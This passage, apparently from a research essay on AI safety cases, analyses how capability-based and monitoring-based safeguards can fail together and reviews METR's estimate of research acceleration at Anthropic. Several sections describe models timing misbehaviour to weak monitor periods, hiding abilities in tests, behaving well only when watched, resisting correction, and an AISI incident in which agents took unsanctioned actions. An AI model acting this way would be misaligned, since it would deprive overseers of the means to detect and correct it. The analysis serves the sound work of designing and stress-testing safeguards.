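The middle row is the 0.5% for independent failures plus an amount for the correlation. For two yes-or-no events, that amount is the correlation times the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90, which here is 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2%. The total is about 2.5%, so even a correlation of 0.3 makes joint failure about five times as likely as it would be under independence. The ceiling is 5% because the two arguments cannot fail together more often than the inability argument fails.

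Nobody knows the right correlation for this pair. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of layered defences against harmful prompts, which found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen measurable pairs. Those layers all protected one model, however, and had more in common than a capability test and a monitor. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring dependence when one AI system writes code and another checks it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. A result of 1 means independence, and the middle row of the table would score about 4.9. A company could calculate this ratio for its own safety case only after its inability argument had proved false in several cases.

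The 5% and 10% are therefore degrees of belief, as such figures usually are in arguments about rare disasters. The result is the probability that both safeguards fail, not the probability of a catastrophe, which would also require a model to do something seriously harmful while neither safeguard was working.

The safety case for the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station also used a two-part argument. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much confidence a second argument adds. In one of their examples, a single argument has a 10% chance of resting on false assumptions, and its evidence leaves another 10% of doubt even if the assumptions are true, so it supports 81% confidence. A second argument of the same quality raises this to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both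 sets of assumptions are false. If that chance is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%, and if it is 10%, the second argument adds nothing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is usually an unreasonable assumption. If engineers discover that one set of assumptions is false, they have also learned that they "do not understand things well", and they should trust the other set less. Nuclear risk analysts already do something similar under a method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. When they find a deficient component, they also adjust the probability that its backups will fail from the same cause. By the same reasoning, an AI company that finds its agents more capable than its tests had shown should immediately lower its confidence in its monitor too.

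Choosing arguments with different weaknesses may make them less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider this more plausible for arguments than for machines, because people may understand an argument's weak points better. They expect this approach to take more work, since each argument could assume less and would need more evidence.

### Common-cause failure

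In engineering, a common-cause failure happens when one cause disables several parts meant to back each other up. If a hospital keeps both emergency generators in the basement, a single flood can stop them both. *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that such failures have happened in nearly all complex systems that use redundancy, although the term has no standard definition.

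A shared cause can account for most of the risk even if it is rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an event that defeats both safety arguments, such as a sudden jump in the agents' abilities, and that all other failures are unrelated. If the arguments' total chances of failure are still 5% and 10%, the chance that both fail is 2.2%, and about nine tenths of that comes from the shared event. Halving the chance of the monitor's other failures would lower the 2.2% only to 2.1%, while halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to 1.2%. A company that keeps improving its monitor could therefore be neglecting the larger source of risk.

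Both safeguards can also fail together without a single event causing both failures, because some situations are hard for every safeguard. For example, half of a company's new models might resemble their predecessors, while the other half come from an unfamiliar training method. Suppose the inability argument fails for 1% of the familiar models and 9% of the unfamiliar ones, and monitoring fails for 2% and 18%, respectively. The averages are still 5% and 10%, and the failures are unrelated within each group. But the chance that both safeguards fail is 0.82%, compared with 0.5% if their failures were independent across all models. Ghanem traces this reasoning to Eckhardt and Lee, who used it to explain why separate teams of programmers make mistakes in the same places.

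In 1986, Knight and Leveson confirmed the effect with 27 programmers who separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They collected 48 working versions from different agents, models and programming languages and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

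A second safeguard can be useful even when its failures are correlated with the first's. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about 68% of the groups never failed. But their test inputs were random, and the programs were not trying to defeat the vote.

### What alignment techniques have in common

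Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the same idea to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. They point out that if ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

They used published research and their own reasoning to judge which of seven conditions might cause each of seven techniques to fail. The conditions include sudden gains in capability, models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, collusion between AI systems, and the possibility that judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.

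The three cheapest techniques were training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, including sudden capability gains and early deception. They judged the two that involve AI supervisors vulnerable to collusion as well. They attribute the overlap to the standard training process that all three techniques rely on.

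Other combinations looked better. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose deception but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion does not affect this method, but early deception might. Dung and Mai think the two methods could cover almost all the conditions if developers can make them work together. Two other proposals were more radical and had the fewest weaknesses, but they would probably be too expensive for companies in a race.

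Dung and Mai's analysis was exploratory and included no experiments, and its text and summary table are inconsistent in places, for example on whether one of the radical proposals is vulnerable to deception. A count of shared weaknesses does not measure how likely each one is, so it cannot supply a correlation for the formula. More importantly for a two-layer safety case, Dung and Mai left out monitoring and capability tests. They suggest that these could be valuable additions because they work so differently from training methods. That is a reason to hope for a lower correlation, but they did not test it.

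### A model that chooses its moment

A serious objection to borrowing figures from engineering is that a model with harmful aims might choose to act when a safeguard is weak, whereas a flood is no more likely to come on the day a pump is out for repair. Suppose a monitor catches all misbehaviour in 49 weeks out of 50 and misses half of it in the remaining week. A model that misbehaves at random times has a 1% chance of escaping notice, but one that can recognise the bad week and wait for it has a 50% chance. Similarly, two safeguards that are rarely weak at the same time give little protection against a model that can wait until both are weak.

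Clymer and colleagues describe models that behave well until they see a promising opportunity to misbehave, and groups of models that wait to act together. Unrelated faults tend to show up in small numbers first, which gives a developer time to react, but coordinated misbehaviour might come with no warning. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

The best reply is that a good control argument relies on a red team rather than on the record. It assumes the model will follow the best strategy available to it, including waiting, and the red team's job is to find that strategy. In the example, the red team should look for the bad week and report a miss rate of 50%, and the company could then fix whatever goes wrong that week. The red team also has some advantages over the model, since it knows the countermeasures, can try one attack after another, and can use AI to help. The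 model would have to work out when the monitor is weak and hide its aims until then. If it needed help from other models, it would also have to coordinate with them over channels the company can watch. Developers can test for some of these abilities.

This reply seems right for models that the red team can still out-think. It is weaker in the case that matters most for joint failure, where the inability argument has failed because the model is more capable than anyone realised. A red team that misjudged the model's abilities has probably misjudged its strategies too. Clymer and colleagues accept that a superhuman system might find plans no red team has considered, but they note that it might not be able to devote enough of its compute to planning an escape.

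The formula still applies to a model that chooses when to misbehave, but a company can't estimate the probability that B fails from months in which nothing went wrong. It needs results from tests in which people tried hard to beat the monitor, and it should assume a higher probability for a model that may be better at this than they are. Past failure rates are still useful for accidents, including those in which a model carelessly breaks a rule without choosing when.

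## Causes that could defeat both arguments at once

The inability argument and the monitoring argument can fail together even if no model is waiting for a chance to cause harm. Six possible shared causes come up repeatedly: a jump in ability, a shortage of time, hidden capability, AI systems that check each other, more output than people can follow, and competition.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for problems of this kind using methods that engineers developed for accidents in which no single part breaks. They used public documents to model a typical AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. Developers give the agent tasks, reviewers approve its changes, a monitoring system reads its sessions, and managers set the rules for everyone. Carlucci and colleagues then asked how this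 arrangement could go wrong even if each part did an acceptable job. They had no data from inside a company, so they present their answers as possibilities and do not rank them by likelihood. This part of their analysis also assumes that the agent is not trying to evade the controls, so the problems could affect a company whose models have no bad intentions.

### A jump in ability

Both arguments could fail at once if a company switches its agents to a much more capable model. The company's evidence that the old agents couldn't cause a catastrophe was that they got stuck on long projects, but the new agents finish such projects. The monitor may also fail to recognise misbehaviour by the new agents, because staff tuned it on the old agents' records. Carlucci and colleagues call this a model-swap discontinuity, and think it could happen when staff get access to a new model before the company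 has finished testing it or updated the monitor.

Steady improvement can look like a jump. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't repair its mistakes completes 12% of its 20-step projects. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. A company that tested only whole projects would see agents go from failing most projects to completing most of them.

Oversight may not improve as fast as AI capabilities. Some training methods use one AI system to rate another's output, and Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that this works when the rater is much weaker. A monitor that is a generation behind the agents it watches could have similar trouble.

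Switching AI agents from reasoning in text to reasoning in numbers that people can't read could make them more capable and also remove the best evidence monitors have. Today's models often reason in written text before they act, and monitors read that text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, describes this text as the most informative signal currently available to monitors. Researchers are developing models that reason in numbers instead, and *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) points out that an automated researcher aiming for efficiency might adopt such a method. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether these models will replace those that reason in text.

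A jump defeats both arguments only if the agents get better at causing damage and at avoiding notice, and the company deploys them before it improves the monitor. These don't have to happen together. A model might become much better at long coding projects without getting any better at hiding. Taylor and colleagues also note that watching only a model's actions still gives a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. An attempt to copy the company's model to an outside computer looks suspicious however clever the agent is, but subtle sabotage of an experiment can look like an honest mistake. The company could also wait to deploy the new model until the tests and the monitor are ready, if it has the time.

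### A shrinking safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between what a model can do now and what would be dangerous, measured in months of progress. It equals calendar time only while research keeps its old pace. In general:

time available = safety margin ÷ research acceleration

A six-month margin therefore lasts three months at double the old pace and about 18 days at ten times.

Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the company can respond. Suppose it tests its agents every 30 days for a warning ability that, at the ordinary rate of progress, should appear six months before the dangerous one. Running the tests and interpreting the results takes 14 days, and building and trying out a stronger monitor takes 42. If the agents gain the warning ability just after a test, the company needs 86 days to detect it and prepare the stronger monitor.

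| Pace of research | Time that six months of progress takes | Time left after an 86-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 182 days | 96 days |
| 2 times | 91 days | 5 days |
| 3 times | 61 days | 25 days too late |
| 10 times | 18 days | 68 days too late |

This company can keep up until research reaches about 2.1 times its old pace. Beyond that, the agents become dangerous before the new monitor is ready, and both arguments are in doubt.

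Research may already have reached double the old pace. Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as dramatic once progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is the plausible reason. The company said in a November 2026 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR assessment that the company has already met it. The table also assumes a constant pace. If research started at twice the old pace and its speed doubled every two months, six months of progress at the old pace would take about two months rather than three.

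The ten-times row is much more speculative. According to figures Lermen cites, the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. Together these trends double effective compute every 3.7 months, so six months of ordinary progress is roughly a threefold gain. To make that gain in 18 days, a company would have to get almost all of it from algorithms, because it could not install chips that quickly. Lermen thinks progress could become very fast, but his simple model assumes that automated researchers overcome every bottleneck.

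Delays also matter within a single working session. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews sessions after they end, with a delay of about 30 minutes at OpenAI. A warning may therefore arrive after a reviewer has accepted the agent's code. Anthropic also has a live system that blocks some actions before they take effect, which avoids this delay for the actions it covers.

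A company could shorten its response from 86 days to 21 by testing every week and building the stronger monitor in advance. It could then keep up with research at almost nine times the old pace. But it would have to build that monitor before it had any agents of the kind the monitor must watch.

AI could also speed up work on safeguards, but Lermen expects it to advance dangerous capabilities faster than alignment, because progress in capabilities is easier to score. An agent trying to make a model better at programming can run the model's code and count how many tests pass. On one benchmark of real software problems, the best scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. No such count exists for honesty, lack of interest in power or willingness to accept correction. Researchers find these qualities hard even to define, and someone must also decide what a system should do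 when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

Lermen's contrast seems right, though less sharp than he makes it. He mentions that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, already has some benchmarks. Companies can also score many monitoring tasks, for example by planting known misbehaviour in records and counting how much the monitor finds. He also says that models can't fake high performance on capability tests, but current systems do sometimes cheat on tasks. The difference is probably largest when researchers want to know why a model behaves well, since a model could have more than one motive for behaving well in a test.

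### Hidden capability

A hidden capability, which is an ability that a model has but does not show in tests, can mislead a company twice. The model fails the tests for dangerous abilities, so the company concludes that it is harmless. The company then uses the same model as the attacker in a trial of the monitor. The model attacks poorly, the monitor catches nearly everything, and the company concludes that the monitor is strong enough.

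Testers may miss an ability by accident, because they wrote poor instructions or gave the model the wrong tools. The inability argument is then false, but the monitoring argument may still hold, as a company relying on both would want. The model has no reason to conceal the ability in its daily work, so a monitor or a staff member could well notice it there.

Deliberate concealment is more dangerous, but it requires more of the model, which has to recognise tests, have some reason to do badly in them, and keep doing badly across many tests and through any extra training meant to bring the ability out. Taylor and colleagues say that models which behave differently when they recognise a test already threaten the validity of some alignment audits, which check for unwanted aims. Recognising a test is not enough to show concealment, however, since a model can do so and still try its best.

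A model that behaved well whenever it believed someone was watching could also lead the company to relax its controls, because its monitoring record would look good.

White-box methods examine the patterns inside a model rather than its answers, so they do not depend on the model's behavior. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have begun using simple versions in some products, but consider the methods a promising backstop that is not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. As Dung and Mai warned, early deception might defeat some of these methods too, since developers apply them only after the model has acquired its abilities.

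A model can probably conceal some abilities more easily than others. Companies train models heavily on programming and research tasks, where a model that held back would receive less reward. They have less reason to train models to sabotage experiments undetected, so poor results on a test of that ability deserve more suspicion.

### AI systems that check AI systems

In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, the agent writes code and an explanation of it. A developer submits both, a reviewer accepts them, and the agent reads the enlarged codebase when it starts its next task. After months of this, the agent has written many of the tests, documents and examples that define what normal work looks like. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch the bias may contain it too.

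Such a bias can undermine both safety arguments. If the company's agents underestimate how dangerous a skill is, they may leave it out of the capability tests they write, which makes the inability argument look sound. They may also leave it out of the monitor's instructions, so no alert appears when a model uses the skill.

A human reviewer may not notice. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to check whether the code does what the agent says, instead of forming an independent view. They expect this to affect careful reviewers with plenty of time as well as hurried ones.

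Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, created a small version of the problem by having language models repeatedly revise programs that must check for permission before acting. One kind of revision saved effort by storing the result of the check and checking again only when a local version number changed. It passed all the tests. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone could withdraw permission further up the chain without changing that number, and the revised programs kept acting without permission.

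When the selection software ranked programs by their old test scores, it kept the same unsafe program to the end in 22 of 48 histories of such revisions, even though the archive contained a correct one every time. All 22 came from one of the two models that did the editing, so the rate may not apply to other systems. The programs were also small, and the models that edited them never changed, whereas a real company would also be replacing its models. The result is still relevant because the agents had already written the repair. The flaw persisted because the software relied on scores from before the rules changed.

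A flaw can spread this way if the same model, or a close relative, does the work and also writes the checks. A company can reduce the risk by using models from different developers, keeping some tests that agents cannot edit, and preserving an older version for comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original programs still worked correctly after the rules changed. Using different models does not guarantee that their errors will be independent, though, as programs by different coding agents failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Lermen sees a deeper difficulty. Alignment research has to produce a trustworthy AI overseer, so if that research is lagging, the company may not have one when it needs it.

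### More work than people can follow

Lermen uses round numbers to compare how much automated researchers might write with how much people could read. If 10,000 agents each produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would together average about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of the agents' output. If the number of agents then grew with the world's AI computing capacity, the share those people could read would fall below one in a million within four years.

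Nobody needs to read all of this, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't read every researcher's notes. Much of it would be intermediate work, and AI systems can summarise it. But a summary for human readers would have to leave out nearly everything, and those readers could not tell from the summary alone whether it omitted something important.

Both arguments get weaker if staff can't keep up with the AI agents' work. Monitoring gets weaker because people examine a smaller share of what the agents do. The inability argument gets weaker because people need to know roughly what a system can do before they can decide what to test. For example, agents might make hundreds of small improvements to the tools, data and training methods. If nobody understood how these improvements worked together, staff might not think to test for the resulting ability.

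Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI-produced work to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They build on Lin and colleagues (2026), who propose that oversight depends on a threshold of understanding. As people hand over more of the work to AI, they understand less of it, and below the threshold they may still approve each change but have no real basis for refusing one. Lin and colleagues suggest periodic tests in which people explain the work without help from AI, and Bodkin and colleagues turn this into a formal audit.

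Their evidence suggests that some people may already be near that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues also note that Anthropic's definition of a task led by Claude requires a person to supervise and approve the work but not to understand it. In the open-source AI projects they studied, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. But remarks by individuals do not show how well people across a company understand its code, and fewer comments could partly reflect cleaner code. There may also be no single threshold, since checking the code for a chart takes less understanding than checking a change to the monitor.

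Hiring more reviewers would help less than one would expect from the numbers alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes weak oversight partly to the mental effort it takes, cognitive biases, and badly designed tools. Lermen adds that people become complacent and check less after the first few results turn out to be fine, and that false alarms make this worse.

Carefully reading a random sample works better, because the sample can stay small no matter how much the agents write. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff do not properly understand a quarter of the company's research projects, an auditor who examines 17 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. For the same chance, the auditor would need to examine 90 projects if the share were 5%, and about 4,600 if a problem affected one project in a thousand. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread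 loss of understanding, but it is a poor way to find a single act of sabotage.

### Competition

A company that fears falling behind can save time on both safeguards. It might give staff a new model before testing finishes, and let agents work for longer with wider permissions. The inability argument then rests on less evidence and has to hold in a riskier setting. The company might also remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the number of changes grows.

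Each decision to loosen a control may be sensible when someone makes it. Carlucci and colleagues call the overall pattern correlated control drift. Pressure to be productive, fatigue from too many alerts, and growing trust in the agents all lead people to loosen controls, until a problem that gets past one control tends to get past the others. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, the same managers set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the monitor's alert threshold, so if those managers become less strict, all three controls loosen together.

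Dung and Mai describe the incentive in terms of a "safety tax", meaning whatever a company gives up in performance, money or time to make a system safe. A company is more tempted to skip safety work when it has to give up more. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Companies would then be most reluctant to pause when more time for safety checks was most needed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, also report that companies increasingly judge a model by how much risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is what rivals have already released, one company's lower standard can justify the next company's.

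Competition defeats both arguments only if it influences the people who control both safeguards and if nothing outside the company holds the standards in place. Written safety frameworks can help, but Carlucci and colleagues found that the published ones name someone who may widen the use of a model before a full audit and nobody with the same power to narrow it. A company may have given someone that power without saying so publicly.

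Competition can also encourage caution, because a company that had a serious accident would lose customers and attract regulators. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedding outside auditors. Such commitments should help most when a company makes them early, before a close race makes them hard to keep.

### When one argument could outlast the other

Monitoring might get stronger as the inability argument gets weaker, because a company can use its best model as the monitor. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a frontier model was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. If the company upgrades the monitor whenever it upgrades the agents, a jump in ability improves the monitor as well as the agents. An AI monitor can also read far more than any human team, which would make the volume of activity easier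 to handle.

Using an AI model to monitor AI agents works if the monitor reports what it finds and does not share the agents' blind spots. A company monitors its newest model partly because it does not fully trust it, so it cannot assume that a monitor made from the same model is reliable. It could use an older model that it knows better, but that monitor would understand less. The optimistic view is most convincing while such a monitor can still follow the agents' work and people can check a sample of its decisions.

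AI could speed up safety research as well, and experiments with automated researchers have begun to test by how much. *Automation collapse*, an essay on how to check such work, considers a case in which AI designs a new safety method and people judge it only by the results of experiments. People would still need to argue that those experiments would expose an unsafe system, which would be much like writing a safety case for a method they had designed themselves. They could instead check the AI's reasoning directly, but only if they could follow it. The essay still allows that automation might make safety research much faster. Safeguards could therefore keep pace if most of the work is running experiments and filling in details, but they would fall behind if the slow part is deciding what the experiments prove.

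Partial failures may also give a company time to react. In July 2026, agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A failure like this can show staff, before anything irreversible happens, that they have misjudged their agents or controls.

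The company still has to act on the failures it detects. When Zhang and colleagues retested the stored programs under the new rules, the software chose a correct one in all 48 histories, although a separate set of tests found unsafe behaviour in six. In another part of the study, the program in use and both proposed replacements failed the tests in 14 cases. A rule that kept the current program left the unsafe one running in all 14, while a rule that restored the original program solved the problem every time.

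Warnings are therefore most useful to a company that retests often and has a safe earlier version it is willing to return to. Lermen worries that a misaligned system far more capable than people might resist correction and prevent its own replacement, in which case no earlier version would help. Even a less capable model could remove much of the warning if it deliberately hid its abilities, because it would have reason to avoid the small failures that staff might learn from.

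## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

How long a safety margin lasts depends on how fast a company's research moves, and outsiders see little of that research. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. The size of the speedup is uncertain, and whether AI was the main reason is disputed.

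### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

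Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company shared test scores for unreleased models but could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. It also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but the public cannot check much of the reasoning.

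The evidence that remains public is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how able each model is, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. A model that gets half of a hard test right therefore ranks above one that gets half of an easy test right. A plain average of benchmark scores would be useless over several years, because new models get almost everything right on the old tests and old models would fail most of the new tests.

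METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it. Other ways of analysing the data gave different estimates. The last column below shows how long Anthropic would now need to make what used to be six months of progress.

| Analysis | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Time for six months of earlier progress |
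|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 3.2 months |
| Main analysis, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2.1 to 4 months |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 2.1 to 5.5 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 4.3 months |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which matters because the index has no natural unit. If a new model solves three quarters of the hardest tasks where its predecessor solved half, the gain could be two points or five, depending on how far apart in difficulty those tasks are. Nobody can measure that directly, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

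Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The later increase could also look larger than it is because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. And as models approach full marks on more of the benchmarks, the index has fewer hard tasks left to distinguish them.

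The unreleased models are the best reason to think the change is real. METR found that they made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. The released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Anthropic, with its Mythos model, and no change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

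Most of the METR team settled on "about twice" as the speedup, based on the redacted evidence as well as the index. They would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. That range fairly reflects what they could know, but it is wide for anyone planning safeguards. Progress that would otherwise take six months would take more than four and a half months at 1.3 times the speed, and two months at 3 times.

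The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, because a benchmark needs answers that someone can score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than anything METR measured. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. AI's ability to sabotage an experiment unnoticed, or to judge which of ten research directions is worth a year's effort, might be improving faster than the index or much more slowly.

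### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast because of AI, its researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in three steps how much more they are getting done.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Cotra treats capability as the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of growth a year. For total annual growth to double from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had been contributing two thirds of the growth instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and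 AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. If experiment compute is fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift is the square of the speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. The result is fairly sensitive to this assumption. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in the formula Kwa uses, the range becomes 3.5 to 7.4.

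The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that discovers improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour uplift may need to be about tenfold after several months, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

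A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

She finds some support in informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. Participants in a May 2026 survey reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work (METR, 2026). Part of the gain in speed comes from tasks that were not worth doing before. Someone who produces a polished chart in five minutes instead of an hour is 12 times faster at making charts,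 but might never have made that chart by hand.

The more serious weakness is in the second step, where Cotra assumes that Anthropic increased its experiment compute no faster than before. The public evidence does not establish this.

### Research compute as another cause

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, and progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

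An acceleration of this size can happen without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI contributed little to AI research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and with more training by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. A new training method of similar importance could have contributed to the more recent speed-up. METR's interviews and internal data somewhat reduce the risk of wrongly attributing that speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted the details others would need to check the attribution.

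METR ruled out training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it overlooked the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers code and prepare twice as many experiments, a sensible company will obtain about twice as much compute to run them, since the extra experiments would otherwise wait in a queue.

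His calculation uses the same formula as Kwa's, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 1.46, and doubling research compute as well multiplies it by a further 1.37, which doubles the pace overall. Labour is therefore credited with 55% of the increase and compute with 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article by an AI model about Tadepalli's post, attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and 36 to research compute. The remaining 20% of the acceleration is unexplained.

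Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following year. Tadepalli interprets this to mean that Anthropic can buy or reassign more compute.

Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from how a rational company would behave, without access to Anthropic's accounts. His result also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much the company uses. He accepts that this is probably false, because running more experiments means buying scarce chips or taking them from training and customers. If the cost rises with use, the company adds less compute and AI's share of the credit is larger. For that share to reach 80%, though, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling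 of compute.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. On that view, METR's 80% could still be right. Tadepalli's division instead estimates how much faster research would have gone if AI had improved but the company's compute had stayed on its earlier path. His estimate matters for policy because it suggests that limits on research compute would slow the acceleration, and he favours regulation of that kind. It matters less to a team trying to keep its safety tests up to date, because the models improve at the same speed either way.

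Cotra's estimate depends heavily on how much research compute grew. If it grew in step with labour, algorithms could improve two to three times as fast with a labour uplift of only two to three, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The tenfold figure is therefore best read as the labour uplift needed if the company's research compute had only kept to its earlier trend.

### Anthropic's own figures and what they imply

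Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published before METR's assessment, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

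Other figures show faster gains on narrower work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about three times with a May 2025 model to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because a program can time the result exactly, the test measures this one skill well but is a poor guide to research as a whole.

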